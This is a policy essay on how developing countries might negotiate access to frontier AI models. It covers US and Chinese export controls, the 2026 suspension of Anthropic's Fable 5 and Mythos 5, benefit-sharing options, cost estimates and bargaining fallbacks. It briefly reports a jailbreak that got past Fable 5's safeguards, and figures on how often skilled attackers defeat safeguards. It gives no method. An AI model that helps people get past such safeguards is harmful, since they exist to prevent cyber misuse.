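# Negotiating access to advanced AI models: what developing countries can obtain through multilateral agreements

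## Finding out who can grant or withdraw access

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Everyone else uses those models as a customer. A bank in Dhaka or a health ministry in Nairobi sends its requests over the internet to computers that a foreign company runs under a foreign government's law, and either the company or the government can stop the service. Developing countries, defined here as the World Bank's low- and middle-income countries except China, have no company that builds models this capable. If their governments want lasting access, they have to bargain for it, and their negotiators first need to know who on the other side can promise it.

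### Models, weights and the companies that hold them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. During training, the developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model if they also have enough compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run models.

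"Model access" can mean anything from a paid online service to a copy of the model itself. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access. The model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the customer's software sends it questions and gets answers, usually through a programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. A developer can end hosted access within hours, but nobody can recall a copy that a university in Accra has already downloaded.

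The strongest publicly available models in early December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all from American companies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked them in that order in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which users can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first among these, some months behind the closed leaders, and Amazon's Ergo as the best American one. The United States and China also have a large share of the world's computing power, top AI researchers and AI investment, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026).

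A foreign user needs both the developer and the supplier state to allow access. The developer decides whether to release a model, to whom and on what terms. The supplier state is the state whose law can permit or forbid a frontier developer to serve foreigners, in practice the United States or China. In the spring and summer of 2026, the developer and the supplier state each blocked and then allowed access to the same family of models.

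### The company's gate: Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use it as well as defenders, so Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

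On 2 June, after consulting the US government in the preceding weeks, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations that maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and each had to meet security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

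Anthropic did not name the countries in that announcement. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing TechCrunch, lists fourteen that a person familiar with the matter gave to the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only developing country among the fourteen.

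The selection rule largely explains that. It favours suppliers of very widely used software, few of which have their headquarters in poor countries. A small state's electricity operator may need the tool badly but serve far fewer than 100 million people. Anthropic argues that other countries benefit anyway, because most of the partners serve many of them and a repaired program is safer for everyone who uses it. That is true, but it does not help to secure software that a ministry wrote for itself. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools and that it meant to widen the programme's geographical reach, but it set no date for doing so.

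### The government's gate: June 2026

Anthropic released two further models on 9 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company had to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without an individual licence from the Commerce Department, or face criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported these terms from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality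 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

The government and the company disagree about why this happened. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others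 to check.

In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company declined to sell them to the Pentagon on terms that allowed any lawful use. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, though nobody has proved this. Either way, customers in Jakarta lost the service because of a dispute between an American company and its own government, and nothing Indonesia did could have prevented it.

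Access returned in stages, with Americans first. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. According to the text printed in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the entities on an attached list, and had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". More than 100 US companies and institutions regained the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5, the version ordinary foreign customers had been using, remained unavailable.

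The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to what it called a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limit. The company objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the tools from users and "global partners who need them". Winter-Levy and the Carnegie co-authors go further, writing that the government barred the public release. If OpenAI's wording is accurate, Washington held back a frontier model without issuing an order, and a foreign customer would have had no legal act to challenge.

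On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Neither side has published a list of conditions, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which assurances had persuaded officials. What Anthropic undertook is public, though. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds four commitments to the US government:

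- early access to important new models and their safeguards, for testing before release;
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic owes none of these to a foreign government or customer. The end of the licence requirement also did not immediately restore access to Mythos 5 abroad. On 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about international partners. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was back, but did not specify which partners abroad were covered.

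### The legal basis, as far as anyone knows it

The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the United States. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually changes those regulations in public, but it can also write privately to a company to say it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

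Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order was broader, applying to every foreign national, including Canadians and Kenyans. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that.

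It is also doubtful whether a person who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on them would mainly catch the company's foreign engineers.
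- **The model's answers.** Some answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needs to build a cyberattack tool. That would justify blocking those answers. It justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the filters do not work, which was the very fact in dispute.
- **Use of the running model.** Here Commerce is on its weakest ground. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June.

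Commerce could reply that access leaks technology even though the weights stay put, because foreign laboratories can practise distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a strong model and training a weaker one on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can, with effort, work backwards from the machine-readable form of a program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form as an export, so it would be odd to treat distillation more severely.

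Congress seems to have shared the doubt. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of American technology that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes the bill as an amendment to the 2018 Act, and legislators would have had little need to add a power that Commerce already had. The bill was still pending at the end of June. If it becomes law, the best legal argument against another order like the one in June will largely disappear.

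No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The legal objections look strong, but they did not help anyone abroad, because a company facing criminal penalties will comply with an order before challenging it, and this one ended before a judge could rule. Negotiators should therefore assume that a single American cabinet secretary can cut off hosted access within hours.

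### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The revision would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted, meaning exporters could still sell them abroad if they complied with the rules. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, gives examples of the proposed bans: the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that serve national defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation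 models, advanced agents* (2026) summarises the draft as covering top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters.

The Chinese ministries set a different limit from Lutnick's. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), their draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not use through websites, apps and APIs. A Chinese company could therefore keep serving users in Lagos online without an export licence, but would need one to install a model with restricted technology on a Nigerian ministry's own computers.

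Technology already public through open-source releases or published papers is exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. These provisions deserve more attention than the bans, because many developing countries' best alternative to American hosted models is a Chinese model they can download. The models they have already downloaded are safe, but future releases would still need a license, which would seem to give Beijing a say over whether the next strong Chinese model comes out with open weights.

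It is hard to judge from a draft how strictly the ministries would use these powers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that they presented it as routine management of technology trade, aimed at no particular country. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The ministries took comments until 15 November, with a final list to follow, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) summarises remarks by Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who pointed out that this applies even to exports already under way. China has thus started to record who is sending what abroad before deciding which exports to stop.

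### Whether any agreement already obliges access

A multilateral agreement is an agreement among three or more states. It may be a treaty, which is legally binding, or a declaration, which is only politically binding. The G7 idea of access for "trusted partners" could take either form. Project Glasswing consists of arrangements between one company and its chosen partners, so it is neither a treaty nor a declaration.

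No multilateral agreement in force appears to oblige a state or company to provide access to a frontier model. The closest in trade law is the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, under which each member lists the services it will open to foreign suppliers. If Ghana has listed the relevant service, the agreement helps an American developer sell there, but it does not give Ghana a right to be served. The agreement also has an exception for essential security interests. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI and contains no duty to supply AI.

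A contract with the developer does not guarantee access. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all its paying customers, despite their contracts, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using those models and the company could not tell which users were foreign. A developing country can rely on a promise of access only if the promise also binds the supplier state.

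## Deciding what kind of access to ask for

"Access to AI" could mean a discount on a chatbot or a copy of the best model in the world, and suppliers will grant the discount far more readily. Before a government seeks a binding promise from a supplier state, it has to decide what it wants to use the model for and which promise would make that use possible.

### What "benefit sharing" covers

Much of the writing on this question uses the term benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI to other countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research group Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the proposals by what the supplier shares. The supplier can share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. It can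 also give access to finished systems through applications, APIs or open-weight models, or share the proceeds.

Development agencies mostly want growth and better public services. Developing countries may care as much about self-determination, meaning the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside influence. Supplier states want markets for their companies, diplomatic support, and sometimes other countries' participation in safety agreements. These aims can conflict. Cheap hosted access may raise growth quickly while deepening a country's dependence. Access to computing power does more for self-determination, but it worries supplier states more.

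Dennis and colleagues list five ways in which benefit sharing could disappoint. Markets may spread the gains anyway. Companies and governments may refuse to pay. Wider access may help people do harm, or push developers to skip safety tests as competition grows. Rivalry between the United States and China may limit what either will share. A supplier may also use the arrangement to put pressure on the recipient. Negotiators should take this last danger most seriously, because a country that has planned around a promised benefit can end up more vulnerable when the supplier withdraws it than it would have been without the benefit.

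In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) call both "sharing" and "benefits" nebulous and contested, since sharing may look a lot like dependency and talk of benefits leaves out the extraction behind the profits. The vagueness also lets a supplier that has promised to share the benefits of AI hold a week of seminars and declare the promise kept. The supplier would find it harder to pretend it had delivered a stated amount of use, at a stated price, of any model it sells at home.

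Eight months later Wiaterek co-wrote *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues treat danger as a possible side effect of sharing, whereas this framework makes preventing it part of the bargain. That should reassure suppliers, though suppliers and recipients would still have to agree on what is fair.

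A workshop in Oxford produced more concrete ideas, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative set out in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) ahead of India's AI summit in February 2026. One was a public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payments system, with efficient basic models, multilingual datasets and computing credits from Indian supercomputers. Another was to license proprietary models on cooperative terms, as patent pools have done for medicines. Because the infrastructure would not include a frontier model, India and its partners could start building it without any frontier developer's consent.

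### Ten possible requests

The table lists requests roughly from weakest to strongest. A share of profits comes last because a country can spend money on anything, although money alone does not oblige anyone to sell the country a model.

| Request | What the country can do with it | Cost to the supplier | Security risk | How easily the supplier can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination by nationality | Buy what other customers can buy | Little money, but less freedom for its government | That of ordinary sales | Within hours |
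| Lower prices or free credits | Give more staff a model | Lost revenue, perhaps recovered from new customers | That of ordinary sales | At the next price change |
| Reserved running capacity | Keep services going at busy times | Chips it cannot sell to others | That of ordinary sales | Within hours |
| Early access for defenders | Fix software flaws before attackers find them | Vetting and support | Moderate: attackers could use the same tool | Within hours, but repairs last |
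| Deep access for evaluators | Test models before release | Staff time and some trade secrets | Moderate to high: testers learn how safeguards fail | At the next release |
| Licensed local or regional operator | Keep data under local law | A secure data centre | High: thieves could copy the weights | Depends on who holds the off switch |
| Right to adapt the model | Improve it in local languages | Small if the developer hosts it | Moderate: further training can weaken safeguards | Within hours if hosted |
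| Transfer of weights | Run and alter the model without permission | Its most valuable secret | Highest | Practically impossible, but updates can stop |
| Compute and training | Run or adapt open-weight models | Chips, teachers and money | Depends on the amount of compute | Cloud credits at once; chips and skills stay |
| Share of profits | Buy whatever it needs most | The money itself | None directly | Easy for a pledge, hard for shares already transferred |

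Most kinds of access on the list are safer to offer when they can be revoked. The developer can switch off anything that runs on its own computers, but a supplier that grants permanent access accepts a risk it cannot undo. Skills and repaired software are exceptions because they last and carry little danger, though negotiators tend to undervalue them.

### Buying on the same terms as everyone else

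A promise not to discriminate by nationality would require little of a developer today, because most countries can already buy the leading services. Dennis and colleagues counted nine UN member states where Anthropic's Claude was unavailable in January 2025, including Libya, Myanmar and Venezuela. The promise would matter more if that list grew. Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that the G7 was discussing "trusted partner" access to American models in June 2026. Countries not counted as trusted partners would have wanted this protection. But the shutdown of Fable 5 that month showed that the promise would have to bind the supplier state.

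Lower prices are probably the easiest request to win. Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already charge different prices in different countries to make money. Even so, no leading AI developer had adopted prices that rise with local incomes by early 2025. Dennis and colleagues doubt that deep cuts would come easily, since some developers were reportedly running at a loss and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. A contract with a named ministry avoids the second problem. The supplier state can also pay part of the bill, but past sums are small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology.

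Reserved capacity means that the developer sets aside enough chips to answer one customer's requests even when demand from other customers is high. A tax office needs this in the week when returns are due. Free access tends to come with tight limits. In January 2025, for example, Google let programmers use Gemini 1.5 Pro through its API without charge, but only for 50 requests a day. A government offered free credits should therefore ask how many requests it can send on its busiest day.

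### Early access for defenders, deep access for testers

Early access gives the people who protect banks, power grids and hospitals a head start over attackers. That head start can be short. Project Glasswing's first partners had Mythos for less than three months before a public version went on sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But the public version's stricter safeguards may also hinder defenders, because some of their work resembles hacking. An electricity company in Accra that waits for the general release may therefore get a less useful tool.

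According to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026), customers can now get the looser version, Mythos 5.2, only through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A modest and useful request would be for Anthropic to verify hospitals and utilities in developing countries using published criteria that do not depend on how many people they serve.

Suppliers have their own reasons to agree, since a cyberattack can spread across borders. In a summary of the full report, Clare, Manning and Dennis single out defensive applications as likely to have fewer downsides than some other things a supplier might share. One precedent is the satellite-tracking data that the United States gives other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit.

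Deep access is for a government's own testers, who may examine a model before its release and try to break its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute does this work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* assesses what models released between 2022 and October 2025 can do and how well their safeguards hold. A Kenyan institute could check whether safeguards that work in English also work in Swahili, which a foreign tester might never test.

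However, few countries have the specialists, and testers who know how to defeat the safeguards become a security risk. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A developer will want to know who else might learn a method that works. Most small states would do better to ask for test results or share one regional team. In 2024, the British institute was already setting up channels to exchange evaluation information with foreign partners.

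### Moving the model into the country

Under a licensed-operator arrangement, a company in Nairobi or a regional data centre would run the model while the developer kept ownership of the weights. Tax and medical records could then stay under local law. Existing surcharges for controlling where a model runs give a rough idea of the price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* (2026) lists a 10% surcharge on Fable 5 for work that must run in the United States, and ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows about the same for OpenAI's best model in named American regions. The United States already has many data centres, so running a model in Nairobi would presumably cost more.

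Local hosting protects supply only if the operator can keep running the model after a political dispute. The developer will want a remote off switch in case someone steals the weights, and the supplier state may insist on one. That state would probably have to approve the hosting anyway, under American export law or China's draft controls. If the switch is controlled from the United States or China, local hosting improves privacy and perhaps speed, but adds little security of supply.

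The right to adapt a model matters most where the original works badly. Developers optimise most leading models for English speakers, as Dennis and colleagues note, and the models perform worse in other languages. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, can improve that performance. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can limit how far a customer changes its behaviour, and the customer loses the improved version when the service ends. But a ministry that has kept its Hausa or Amharic training data can use it again on an open-weight model. Nigeria already has an open-source multilingual model, N-ATLAS V1.

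A transfer of weights would end the dependence for that one model, provided the country had the chips and engineers to run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release weights in tiers, and only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. In November 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* update. A developer could therefore hand over last year's model without adding much danger, but the country would gain little from it, because anyone can download something about as capable. Newer weights would be more useful to the country, but suppliers are least likely to release them.

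*Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers benefit sharing from the US government's perspective, suggests sharing money and monitored access to private frontier models, and distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A copy of the weights gives a country power that a monitored service does not. For most countries, the weights are probably a poor opening request, unless the aim is to make a later request for hosting by a licensed operator look moderate.

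### Chips, skills and money

A country can use compute to run an open-weight model, fine-tune it, or train a small one for a single task. Governments could pool compute, as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, but this will not make them frontier developers. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and compute achieves little without engineers and data. It also matters who decides how to divide the computing hours. Duke Deep Tech, a university programme, concluded after an event on the subject that shared compute protects a country's agency only under transparent and legitimate governance.

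The security risk depends on scale. A few hundred chips for a university are unlikely to alarm anyone, but a supplier might fear that a large cluster would be used to train dangerous models. Cloud companies could address this concern by checking what kind of work their customers run, which would make rented compute safer to offer and also easier to withdraw.

Nobody can revoke training after it has been given, but the people trained can leave the country. Only about one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had reportedly stayed there as of 2022. A country that accepts a training programme but has no local jobs for its graduates may end up supplying staff to the frontier developers at its own expense.

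Sharing profits avoids most of the security problems, but it takes money directly from the supplier. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, possibly set as a fraction of world output. The promise costs them little to make because they may never have to pay. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors.

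A fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends would be harder to undo. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Someone would still have to put money in, and the record on aid is discouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income.

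### The bill for one million public employees

Before asking for a discount, a government should work out what the discount is worth. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that one million public employees each use 20,000 tokens a day for 250 working days:

1,000,000 × 20,000 × 250 = 5 trillion tokens a year

Each dollar on the price of a million tokens therefore adds $5 million to the annual bill. The average price depends on the mix of input and output, because the text a model generates (output) costs more than the text it is given (input). Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, according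 to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). If three-quarters of the tokens are input, the average price per million is 0.75 × $8 + 0.25 × $40 = $16 for the two more expensive models and $4 for Sol.

| Share of tokens that are input | Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, per year | GPT-6.2 Sol, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $56 million | $14 million |
| 75% | $80 million | $20 million |
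| 50% | $120 million | $30 million |

In the middle row, half-price Fable would save the government $40 million a year. Choosing Sol would save $60 million without any negotiation. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends Sol for everyday work, which is most of what a million clerks, teachers and nurses would use it for. A sensible government might buy the cheaper model for nearly everyone and negotiate for the best one for the few thousand people whose work needs it.

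Repeated text could lower these figures a great deal. If a ministry sends the same rulebook with every question, the developer can store it and charge much less to read it again, at $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and $0.10 for Sol. If two-thirds of the input were repeated, the middle row would fall to about $61 million and $15 million, not counting the fee for storing the text.

Agents, however, could use many more tokens. Anthropic advertises Fable 5 as able to work for days at a time, which takes far more than 20,000 tokens. If only 10,000 employees ran agents that used two million tokens a day each, they would use another 5 trillion a year and double the total. A country that accepts free credits based on its chatbot use could run out well before the end of the year.

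At $80 or $20 per employee, these bills look modest beside a national budget, but a citizen paying alone may struggle to afford access. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a million input tokens and a million output tokens with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18 in early 2025, about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Much better models are now available for less than that, but the very best cost more. The same quantity costs $12 with Sol and $48 with Fable 5.2.

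### Needs that no model meets

About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% were online in 2023, and a study cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 47% of the region's urban residents and 12% of its rural residents had access. Women in the region were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Neither the choice between Fable and Sol nor the outcome of negotiations over them matters to a rural clinic without steady electricity.

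T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the think-tank group that advises the G7, identifies limited access to data as another obstacle and says that outside providers largely fail to meet these countries' development needs. Even a connected hospital may keep its patient records on paper, where a model cannot read them. People also have to catch the model's errors, adapt the office's procedures to its use, and answer to the public for the results. A supplier can help pay for that work or train people to do it, but cannot provide it through an API.

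The UN's scientific panel on AI reached a similar view in November 2026. Countries can use existing services, adapt open models or build their own, but the results of all three depend on data, suitable compute, skills and institutions, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel judged that work on data and its governance has the highest reuse value, although it now attracts the least investment. For example, a land registry that has organized its records in its own languages can still use them if it switches from an American model to a Chinese one.

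## Working out what happens without an agreement

A government that can meet most of its needs without an agreement has little reason to concede much to get one. Its fallback, meaning what it can obtain if the talks fail, limits what it should concede and strongly affects what it will concede. Negotiators should therefore estimate the value of the fallback before they make an offer.

### How the fallback sets the price

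In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties might split the gains from a deal. A party's gain is the difference between what the deal brings it and what its fallback would have brought. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

maximise (coalition's result − coalition's fallback) × (supplier's result − supplier's fallback)

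In an invented example, a coalition of developing countries values frontier access at 10 and its fallback at 7. Serving the coalition costs the supplier 1, and the supplier gets nothing if the talks fail. If the coalition gives the supplier p, in money or something else the supplier values, the coalition gains 10 − p − 7, or 3 − p, and the supplier gains p − 1. The product (3 − p)(p − 1) is largest when p = 2, halfway between the supplier's cost and the most the coalition would give, and the coalition ends with 8.

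| Coalition's fallback | Joint gain from a deal | Coalition gives | Coalition ends with | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 0.25 |
| 9.5 | None | No deal | 9.5 | 0 |

Raising the fallback from 7 to 8.5 leaves the coalition 0.75 better off, even if it reaches an agreement and never uses the fallback. It could sensibly spend up to 0.75 on a data centre for open-weight models just to strengthen its position in the talks. If the talks collapsed, the data centre would be worth the full 1.5. The supplier benefits from a weaker fallback, since its own gain rises from 1 to 2.5 if the coalition's fallback drops from 7 to 4.

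With a fallback of 9.5, the coalition would pay at most 0.5 for access that costs the supplier 1 to provide, so no price is acceptable to both. The coalition still ends up better off than in any other row.

Assuming equal bargaining power probably overstates the power of countries negotiating with the United States or China. If the supplier could take three-quarters of the joint gain, a coalition with a fallback of 7 would give 2.5 and end with 7.5. Negotiators also have to guess each other's figures. A supplier that thinks the coalition's fallback is only 4 may hold out for more than the coalition is willing to give, so a government with a good fallback should show the supplier that it works.

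### Buying commercially

Most countries can already buy hosted access without any agreement between governments, and they would keep buying it if talks failed. Hosted access costs little at the start and provides models that are nearly the best on sale. The British think tank Chatham House argues that relying on one AI superpower can be the most rational choice for states with limited technical capacity or an acute security threat. It also warns that junior partners have few options when the superpower's priorities change.

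Even close allies can lose access. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the organisations that gained access to Mythos on 2 June 2026, and that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut these organisations off ten days later. A ministry in a developing country such as Bolivia can hardly expect better treatment.

A negotiator can allow for this by averaging over good and bad years. If commercial access is worth 9 in a normal year and 5 in a year with a long interruption, and one year in four is bad, the fallback is worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. For most customers, the June interruption was milder than that, because it lasted less than three weeks and other models stayed available. A country can reduce its losses in a bad year by preparing to switch between suppliers, which it can do without anyone's permission.

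*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists several risks of depending on foreign AI besides interruption, including theft of the data that customers send, worse terms of trade, and foreign values built into the models. It describes a choice between dependency and weakness, because a country that avoids foreign AI to stay independent may fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models offer a partial way out of that choice.

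### Running open-weight models

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no data abroad, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the copy. The value of this fallback depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

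These figures grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. They compare the gap in ability to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI, which published their analysis, had put the lag at about three months in October 2025. So the lag has stayed roughly constant while open and closed models have both improved greatly.

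Open-weight models are further behind on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by about seven months on a visual reasoning test that asks about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Cybersecurity is more important, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap there with two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The second is a set of attacks on simulated networks, including an attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the networks as those released nearly seven months earlier. During most of 2025 the gap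 had been six to ten months.

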